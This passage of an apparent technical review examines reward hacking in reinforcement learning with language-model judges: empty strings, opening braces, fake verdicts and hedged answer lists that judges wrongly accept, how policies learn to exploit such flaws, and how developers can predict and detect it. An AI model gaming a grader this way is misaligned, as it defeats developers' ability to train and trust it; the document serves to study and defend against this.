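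A developer can't solve this by blocking the ten strings, because other phrases with similar meanings also pass. Zhao and colleagues searched a corpus of 1.5 million short sentences and words for entries similar in meaning to the three English phrases and tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer on 50.0% of the GSM8K questions and "mental process" on 16.1%.

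### Judge size, reasoning and the question

Zhao and colleagues found that judges in the Qwen2.5 family did not become steadily harder to fool as model size increased. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty strings, but its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agreed with people's (a kappa of 0.10). The acceptance rate for empty strings rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

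The evidence for that pattern comes from one family of models. The two Llama judges differ little, with overall averages of 76.9% for the smaller and 80.6% for the larger. A developer can reasonably conclude that a bigger judge isn't automatically safer, but 7 to 14 billion parameters may not be the best size in other families.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two changes to the grading procedure on Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, the judge reasoned in writing before each verdict, and the majority of five verdicts decided the grade. In the second, the prompt left out the question, so the judge received only the response and the reference. The table gives the average acceptance rates in percent.

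| Test set | 72B: standard | 72B: reasoning and vote | 72B: no question | 7B: standard | 7B: reasoning and vote | 7B: no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

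Reasoning and voting helped the large judge on the two general sets and on AIME, but made it slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. They made the small judge worse everywhere, and its false positive rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The Llama judges mostly improved, though the large one also got worse on GSM8K. Voting can remove only errors that vary from one verdict to the next. If a judge accepts an empty string nine times out of ten, the string will almost always pass a majority vote of five verdicts.

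Leaving out the question lowered the rate on every set for both judges. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges, when given the question, tend to solve it themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. They occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

The explanation fits the mathematical sets well but is probably incomplete. The 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning when it was not shown the question. It also accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of the AIME questions when it was shown them. AIME questions are hard competition problems, and a judge that solved each one itself would often get a different answer from the reference.

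Since some answers can't be compared without the question, Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding it for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere.

### Teaching a judge to reject empty openings

To address this, Zhao and colleagues included empty responses in the judge's training data. They started from the 160,000 graded responses that Su and colleagues had used for their small judge and picked 20,000 of the questions at random. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which typically states what needs to be found but gives no answer. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. None of the ten test strings appeared among the added examples.

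The resulting 7B judge accepted empty strings on 0.1% of questions on average, and its highest rate for any string on any set was 2.9%. The 32B judge's rates were 0.8% and 5.4%. The new examples did not make the 7B judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading. Its agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Su and colleagues' judge, which has the same base model but was trained without the 20,000 examples.

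In the same comparison, Su and colleagues' judge already had an average false acceptance rate of 1.1%, so the new examples could lower it only slightly. The base model, which had no training for grading, averaged 12.6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on ordinary graded responses, although the prompts also differed. The new examples help mainly in the worst cases, such as "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning, where they cut acceptance from 10.9% to 2.0%.

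The remedy also does little about near-matches. By the same calculation as before, the new 7B judge accepts 11% of the wrong responses in VerifyBench-Hard, the same share as Su and colleagues' judge. All the added examples are openings without an answer, so there was little reason to expect the new judge to reject more wrong answers.

A more important gap is that Zhao and colleagues report no training run that used the new judges for the reward. Their tests show that the judges reject ten known strings, but a policy in training can produce many others, including endings that sound like a check of the result. The researchers list such endings as a subject for future work.

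### Judges released in 2026

Most of the general-purpose judges in these tests are now old. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested some newer ones on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer. These include symbols, random characters, openings such as "Thought process:", bare claims to be correct and instructions to the grader.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a response consisting only of an opening brace on 84.7% of the problems. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and rejected nearly everything else. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026 and tested with the same prompt, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, a single affirmative word on 0.4% and none of the other strings. So at least one recent judge rejects the known strings almost every time, but another accepts one of them often enough to ruin a training run. A test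 that used only one or two typical strings could easily have missed the brace.

Training a model to grade answers can increase or reduce the risk that it accepts empty responses. The small judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned accepted the brace on 63% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Yet the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary responses, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%. xVerify-0.5B, which outputs its verdict without reasoning, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems.

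The audit also weakens the case for hiding the question from the judge. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the brace when its prompt contained only the response and the reference. With the same kind of prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 12.1% for the same model on MATH with the question hidden. The two tests used different problems and differently worded prompts. Zhao and colleagues instructed the judge to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, which may account for part of the gap. Hiding the question isn't enough to protect a judge, so developers have to test the exact prompt they will use in training.

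### Strict with answers, lenient with blanks

Many judges are too strict on ordinary answers, although judges also reward empty responses such as a colon. GPT-4o rejects almost half of the correct responses in VerifyBench-Hard and accepts 3% of the wrong ones. Yet it accepts "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6% of the GSM8K questions.

Both results can hold because the false-positive rate depends on which wrong responses the judge sees. Judges may treat wrong answers and empty responses so differently because a wrong answer contains something that contradicts the reference and an empty response doesn't, though none of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

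Judges also differ in how strictly they grade ordinary answers. Li and colleagues tested a range of judges on about 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, mostly at university level, with human labels for the responses. Rough estimates from their accuracy and recall figures suggest that the specialised judge xVerify-8B rejected about 15% of correct responses and accepted 6% to 7% of wrong ones. The general-purpose Qwen3-14B rejected about 6% and accepted about 11%. General-verifier, also a specialised judge, rejected 7% and accepted nearly a third. Two of the paper's tables give contradictory recall figures for some of the other xVerify models, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number.

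Judges reject some correct answers because they read the reference too literally. In one VerifyBench question, five apples are picked and six are left on the tree, and the task is to find the difference. The reference answer is 1, and the response calculates 5 − 6 = −1. The judge rejected the response because of the sign, but the human annotators accepted it. In other cases, the reference leaves out acceptable answers, and a later section covers this problem.

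If a judge often accepts empty responses, a test on typical responses will barely show it, because few of them are empty. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of empty responses and 3% of other wrong answers, and 1% of wrong responses are empty. Its measured false-positive rate is about 3.5%, which looks harmless. If training makes empty responses the norm, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the rate approaches 50% even though the judge hasn't changed.

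## Which judge errors a policy learns to exploit

Training amplifies some of a judge's errors and leaves others unchanged. If a judge accepts one wrong response in five by chance, no kind of wrong response gets a higher average reward than any other, so the policy has nothing to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on the question and the content of the response. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

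### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate f and a false-negative rate g, and its errors are random. A correct response then earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f − g

With a perfect judge, J is 1. If a share p of the responses in a group is correct, the mean reward is f + Jp. When this mean is subtracted, a correct response gets J(1 − p) on average and a wrong one gets −Jp, compared with 1 − p and −p under a perfect judge. Random errors therefore multiply the average difference from the group mean by J, and the update still points in the right direction as long as J is positive.

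Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of the wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. If those errors were random, J would be 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, a correct response would then exceed the group mean by 0.38 on average instead of 0.75. The judge's errors also increase the standard deviation of the rewards in this example, so after dividing by it, the advantage of a correct response falls by slightly more than half, from +1.73 to about +0.76. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90.

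If J is zero, the judge accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and if J is negative, it accepts wrong ones more often. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between correct and incorrect ways of reasoning. In this model, a positive J eliminates the incorrect ones, a J of zero leaves their total share unchanged, and a negative J makes them displace the correct ones. While J is positive, noise mainly affects how fast the policy learns.

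Several groups have tested this by flipping rewards on purpose, and Gupta and Joshi compare their results. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with the 75.9% it reached without flips. With rewards flipped for half of the questions, J was zero and the policy didn't learn.

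Other results fit the theory less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered the score by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The kind of error also matters. In a code-generation experiment by Rad and colleagues, the policy scored 20.8% without errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

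El Mansouri and colleagues found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point and left out the usual clipping, which limits the size of updates. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the setup probably caused part of the loss. A J of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that a run will reach the same accuracy in the time available. These experiments also provide little evidence about errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

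### Errors tied to a feature of the response

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by adding them to a perfect grader. Their questions were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four responses per question. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 new questions.

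| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses half of correct responses at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses correct responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
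| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay learning without much effect on the final result. That holds for Qwen, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct responses.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy learned to avoid them. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. After a delay, both improved at arithmetic. A policy can't always avoid false negatives this way. If a judge rejects every answer in some subject, for example, the policy gets no useful signal there.

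Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the grader accepted answers less than 10% off, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. Of the errors tested, accepting these answers is the most similar to accepting the near-matches in the previous section. A policy that starts out more capable may even get worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already produce nearly correct answers, lost accuracy unless the researchers narrowed the tolerance to 0.01%.

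The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy answered differently when it used each one. Under the "Certainly" rule, it put the word at the start and then usually worked through the sum correctly. Under the "python" rule, it wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output, because it could not run code. Training under this rule therefore rewarded a way of answering that produced wrong results.

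Egashira and colleagues measure this connection with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to the responses containing a trigger. In the example with two correct responses out of eight, a trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 ≈ +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, the value is −0.58.

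They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one run for each. The table gives four examples.

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off too early. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the instructions from its prompt. Rarer harmful phrases, such as "let me verify", disappeared before the policy could exploit them. A trigger is harmless if the policy never produces it. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct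 never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that had ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

The overall error rate did not predict these results. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low, the policy did worse than when the grader accepted both kinds. A one-sided rule accepts fewer wrong answers at the start, but it may push the policy steadily in one direction.

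Whether a policy exploits an error also depends on how consistently the grader makes it. When the grader accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all, probably because ordinary responses soon earned a reward more than half the time, so writing "python" no longer gave an advantage.

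These results come from arithmetic problems with judge errors that the researchers chose. The pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model and two other training algorithms. But a real judge has many flaws at once, and nobody knows in advance which features trigger them.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned shows the same problem with flaws that nobody planted. It was more accurate than the original model but trained a worse policy. To find out why, they had GPT-4o independently grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply, while the rewards based on GPT-4o's verdicts later fell steeply.

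Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. The benchmark average of 55.6% understates the damage because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. With this judge, performance on Skywork-OR1 dropped from 58.7% to 55.5%. The same kind of exploitation occurred on general science questions.

The policy did not exploit the original model or the discriminative judge xVerify-3B-Ia during training on DeepScaleR. Huang and colleagues then tested all three judges on 471 problems with 13 kinds of response designed to fool a judge. The table gives the percentage of responses accepted for six of these kinds.

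| Kind of response | Original model | Fine-tuned judge | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Meaningless text | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Explanation of why the answer is correct, without working | 25.5 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| Fake verdict inserted into the response | 5.3 | 16.1 | 0.4 |
| Verdict wrapped in web-page formatting | 13.6 | 15.5 | 0.6 |

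These rates explain why xVerify was safe, but not why the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge and not the original model. The original model accepted more than a fifth of the empty symbols and twice as much meaningless text as the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original model's flaws. Another possible explanation is that the category averages hide differences on the specific strings a policy might exploit. In the later audit by Lyu and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge accepted the opening brace almost five times as often as the original model did.

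Larger judges did better on average, but specialization in mathematics seemed to make a judge more vulnerable. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the deceptive responses, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%.

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also learn to exploit a judge. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its grader compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence, using exact rules for fields such as ID numbers and a language-model judge for free text. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying simulation platform, reports that an agent learned to exploit an early version of this grader during reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the agent filled its final answer with increasingly complex code-like text, and the judge accepted it. The developers stopped this by adding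 a style check to every task.

In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the published grader, which includes checks against such exploits, on 450 hand-labelled attempts. Of the attempts it accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% for a judge without the exact rules. They don't give these figures for the version the agent exploited, so it is unclear whether an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the flaw.

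### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues set out to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. Training can reinforce a faulty pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, expressed as the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those accepted

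In one experiment, each step had 256 responses. The starting policy wrote an opening brace in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted the brace 69% of the time, so the brace's exposure was 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 accepted responses per step. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, 86% of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.66% of its responses, so its exposure was about 1.5. The policy exploited the brace, although the judge's error rates alone would suggest that it would exploit "Thought process:" first.

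On its own, the policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced such patterns, with only 19 of 174,760 responses matching any of the 14 kinds in the study. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the faulty strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a pattern could be common in one and rare in another while the judge's response to it stayed the same.

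The main experiment had 36 training runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered the combinations of four judges, two levels of question difficulty and the three starting policies. Another nine tested three further judges, and the last three used policies without planted patterns. A program with access to the correct answers was used to detect exploitation but not to give rewards. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test outputs that were wrong, showed the pattern and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

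In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the policy produced a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it when it appeared. That first pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs and the one the policy produced most often in only two, and in five runs it was neither.

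The judge's false-positive rate for each pattern predicts exploitation almost as well as exposure does. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 94% of the time. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not help, since treating less accurate judges as riskier gives the right order only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Exposure improves on the false-positive rate most when a judge has several serious flaws and someone must decide which to fix first.

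Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. Policies began exploiting patterns with twice the exposure in about half as many steps, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main experiment.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten new runs before training. Six used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In all six, exposure correctly predicted the first exploit and the range of steps in which it would begin.

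In each of the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer's patch would. The policy still exploited the judge in all four. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would dominate in three of the runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, a different one took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Patching one known flaw may therefore delay exploitation very little.

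### Hard questions and later takeovers

The policy exploited judge errors only on hard questions, those it had solved in one or two of eight attempts before the planting. Even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 didn't spread on questions it had solved five to seven times.

The group-relative advantage explains most of this. If an empty response is the only one in its group of eight to earn a reward, its advantage is +2.65 (see the table in the first section). If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets only +0.58. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard questions as on the easy ones.

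A pattern must also pass more often than the average response in its group. On the easy questions, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses early in training. A string that passes 60% of the time has no advantage there, but it has a large one on the hard questions, where judges accepted 19% to 23%. The two sets of questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

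The same mechanism allows a second pattern to replace the first. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average acceptance approaches that exploit's pass rate, and only a pattern that passes more often can still gain. In the run from the worked example, the policy began exploiting the brace at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted patterns. In another run, the pattern that could have taken over had already disappeared from the policy's responses. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the one that dominates at the end.

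The study was limited to one small policy, questions with integer answers and 14 known patterns, none of which was a near-match. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Most importantly, the researchers had to plant the patterns, as the three runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

Huang and colleagues' policy found its exploits without any being planted. One difference is that their batches had 8,192 responses. At the rate of 19 in 174,760, a batch that size would contain about 0.9 faulty responses on average, compared with about 0.03 in a batch of 256. A larger batch gives the policy more chances to find a flaw, but each response counts for less in the update. The threshold of 1.92 is therefore unlikely to apply to runs with a different batch size.

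### What to measure before and during a run

Before training, a developer can estimate the policy's exposure to judge errors by sampling the starting policy on the training questions and grading the samples with the exact prompt and settings planned for the run. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples per policy and difficulty level, equal to about 5% of the number of responses in one of their runs. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is very probably below 0.075%.

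This only covers patterns that someone has thought to look for. To find others, a developer can have a second grader check the responses the judge accepts, then read the ones where the two disagree. That could also uncover near-matches. Exposure should work the same way for near-matches, though no experiment has tested this.

During training, the most useful safeguard is a second grader whose verdicts don't affect the reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker. For answers in prose, the second grader usually has to be another language model, which may make the same errors as the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. Occasionally having people grade a small sample reduces this risk.

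The developer can then track the gap between the training reward and the independent score. Some gap is normal. If the judge's error rates stay fixed, the gap is f − (f + g)p, where p is again the share of correct responses. For the judge with rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, this is about +21 percentage points when a quarter of the responses are correct and −4 points when three quarters are. The gap should therefore shrink as the policy improves. If it grows while the training reward rises, the policy has probably found something the judge wrongly accepts.

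Response length is another signal, and tracking it takes less compute because it needs no second grader. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. But the meaningless text that fooled Huang and colleagues' judge was long, and some of Egashira and colleagues' collapsing runs also produced very long outputs, so a sudden change in either direction is worth investigating. A steady length is only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the judge, because adding "Certainly" to an otherwise normal answer hardly changes its length.

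If a trusted grader is too expensive to use at every step, it can still provide some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty grader and a perfect one. Using the perfect grader once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent the early plateaus. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and avoided collapse only when the perfect grader was used every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

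## Responses that offer several answers at once

A hedged response offers several incompatible answers without committing to one. A policy that cannot identify the correct answer can sometimes still earn the reward this way, because the response passes if one of the answers matches the reference and the judge overlooks the others. Hedged responses may be harder for a judge to reject than an empty opening such as "Thought process:", because they may contain the correct answer.

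### When naming several answers pays off

Suppose a question asks what year a bridge opened, and the policy assigns a probability of 0.40 to 1931, 0.25 to 1932 and 0.15 to 1929, with the remaining 0.20 spread thinly over other years. If such probabilities are accurate over many similar questions, a response that names only 1931 earns an average reward of 0.40. If the judge accepts any response containing the reference, "1931 or 1932" earns 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, and adding 1929 raises this to 0.80.

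Most judges will reject some of these responses. Let a be the share of hedged responses containing the reference that the judge accepts. Two answers earn 0.65a on average, which beats a single answer if a is above 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.62. Three answers earn 0.80a, so they pay off if a is above 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. In general, hedging pays off when

a > p / S

where p is the probability of the best guess and S is the total probability of all the answers named. This assumes that the judge always accepts a correct single answer. If it accepts only 90% of them, the thresholds fall to 0.55 and 0.45.

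The threshold depends heavily on how uncertain the policy is. If it gives each of ten answers a 10% chance of being correct, listing all ten earns more expected reward than giving one once the judge accepts more than 10% of such lists. If it gives one answer a 90% chance and the next 5%, listing both earns more only if the judge accepts more than about 95% of such responses. Hedging is therefore mainly a risk on hard questions.

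Early in training, the thresholds may be even lower, because a policy doesn't always write its best guess. If it samples single answers in proportion to their probabilities, their average reward is only 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² ≈ 0.25. Hedging then earns more than a single answer when the acceptance rate is above about 0.38 for two answers or 0.31 for three.

A grader can give a hedged response a smaller reward the more answers it names, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. The table gives the average reward in the example under several scoring rules, where k is the number of answers named.

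| Scoring rule | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any response containing the reference | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Accept 60% of hedged responses containing it | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Score 1/k if the reference is among the answers | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| F1 score, 2/(k + 1) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Subtract 0.20 for each extra answer | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Subtract 0.30 for each extra answer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

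If a response that names k answers scores 1/k when one of them is correct, its expected score is the average probability of those answers. Hedging therefore never scores higher on average than giving only the most likely answer, and it scores the same only when all k answers are equally likely.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the named answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference that the response contains). If one of k answers is correct, precision is 1/k and recall is 1, so the score is 2 × (1/k) / (1/k + 1) = 2/(k + 1). Giving both answers, which together have a 0.65 chance of including the correct one, therefore scores 2/3 × 0.65 ≈ 0.43 on average, slightly more than giving only the first. A second answer raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first.

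Judges that give partial credit can create the same incentive. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains a search agent with a judge that scores answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If such a judge gave "1931 or 1932" a score of 0.75 whenever one of the years was right, the response would average 0.49, more than a single guess would. If the judge gave it 0.5 instead, the response would average only 0.33.

### Lists that search systems learned to write

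The clearest examples of this behaviour come from search agents whose reward depended on matching words. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that an exact-match reward led the policy to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. The check therefore probably accepted any answer containing the reference, instead of requiring an exact match. The researchers switched to a word-level F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers.

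*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared three rewards. When the check accepted any answer containing the reference, the policy often wrote long responses that included the correct answer and irrelevant information. Exact match gave shorter responses but worse test results, and using the F1 score as the reward worked best.

*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter search agent for the share of the reference's words that its answer contained, and the agent padded its answers with irrelevant text. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the agent then exploited the reward by listing several candidate answers. The penalty applied only when an answer was more than eight times as long as the reference, so for a two-word reference the agent could give eight two-word guesses without penalty.

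Wu and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to compare the answer with the reference and give a reward of 0 or 1. This scored 34.7 points higher than the plain word-recall reward and 19.5 points higher than the length penalty. They report that it solved the reward hacking. But the same judge apparently also graded the results, as in Su and colleagues' experiments, so the gain may be overstated.

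None of these studies shows a policy learning to list incompatible answers because a judge with a reference accepted such lists. The closest case is in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a policy learned to write critiques and a prompted language model compared them with human ones. When the reward measured only recall, the policy wrote far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. When the reward was an F1 score, the policy later began to repeat identical critiques, and the researchers had to tell the comparing model to check for repetition first. But several critiques can be valid at once, so the policy was padding its output, not listing incompatible answers.

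*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite TikTok search queries, using the video a user had just watched as context. The model learned to cover several possibilities, with a reward that used no reference answer. The reward came from the relevance model that ranks TikTok's search results, and it rose when a rewritten query was a better match for videos that users clicked than for videos they ignored.

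The policy learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video, and the clicked videos tended to cover more of the possible intents than the ignored ones. The extra clauses therefore raised the scores of the clicked videos and barely changed those of the ignored ones. The relevance model also received only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite, so there was no penalty for exceeding that limit.

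The reward measures kept improving during this drift. The team noticed it because rewrites were getting longer and more of them were hitting the 30-token limit. They added a penalty of about 3% of the reward for rewrites that hit the limit. In a comparison on the same week of data, the penalty cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites hitting the limit from 82% to 38%, while the reward measures rose slightly.

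Such a small penalty was probably enough because the extra clauses had raised the reward only slightly. Training compared the two best and two worst of 30 rewrites, so a slight change in reward could change which ones it reinforced. The comparison used logged data and doesn't show whether users had been worse off with the longer queries. Covering two meanings may be right when a query is ambiguous.

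### Broad answers, revisions and extra reasons

A response can also hedge without listing several answers. "The early 1930s" covers both 1931 and 1932, so in the example it has a probability of at least 0.65 of being true. If the bridge opened in 1931, the response is not false, and a judge that checks only for contradictions will accept it.

A policy can also answer 1931, then change it to 1932 in its last sentence. If the judge always grades the final answer, the policy gains nothing by giving both years. If the judge accepts the response whenever either year matches, the policy again earns 0.65. Rejecting every revised answer would be a poor solution, because a policy should correct its mistakes.

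A response can also surround one correct answer with unnecessary reasons. The policy may be quite sure of the answer, but the incentive is similar if extra reasons can only help. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a setting where a program could compute the true reward of every response.

One experiment used access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and the website involved. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. Qwen3-4B had to explain a decision, and its true reward was essentially an F1 score comparing the features it cited with the ones that determined the decision.

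In some runs, the grader that supplied the training reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. The true reward was 0.731 before training, and the table shows the results after 150 steps.

| Grader that supplied the reward | True reward | Features cited, start to end |
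|---|---|---|
| Exact, run 1 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Exact, run 2 | 0.905 | 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency only, run 1 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Sufficiency only, run 2 | 0.639 | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

In the first sufficiency run, the grader's score rose to 0.940 while the true reward fell. One explanation from late in the run cited eight features, but only three mattered. The sufficiency grader scored it 1.00 and the exact grader scored it 0.55. Explanations became shorter in both sufficiency runs, from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58, so a developer watching only response length would have missed the padding.

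The effect was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and two base models. The sufficiency grader lowered the true reward compared with exact grading in all ten runs, by 0.017 to 0.096, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss had averaged 0.218 in the original experiment. They could not explain the difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

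The run with a language model did no harm, but it provides little evidence of how judges treat padded answers, because the model only identified which features an explanation cited. A formula then computed the score and penalized irrelevant features.

### Making the policy commit

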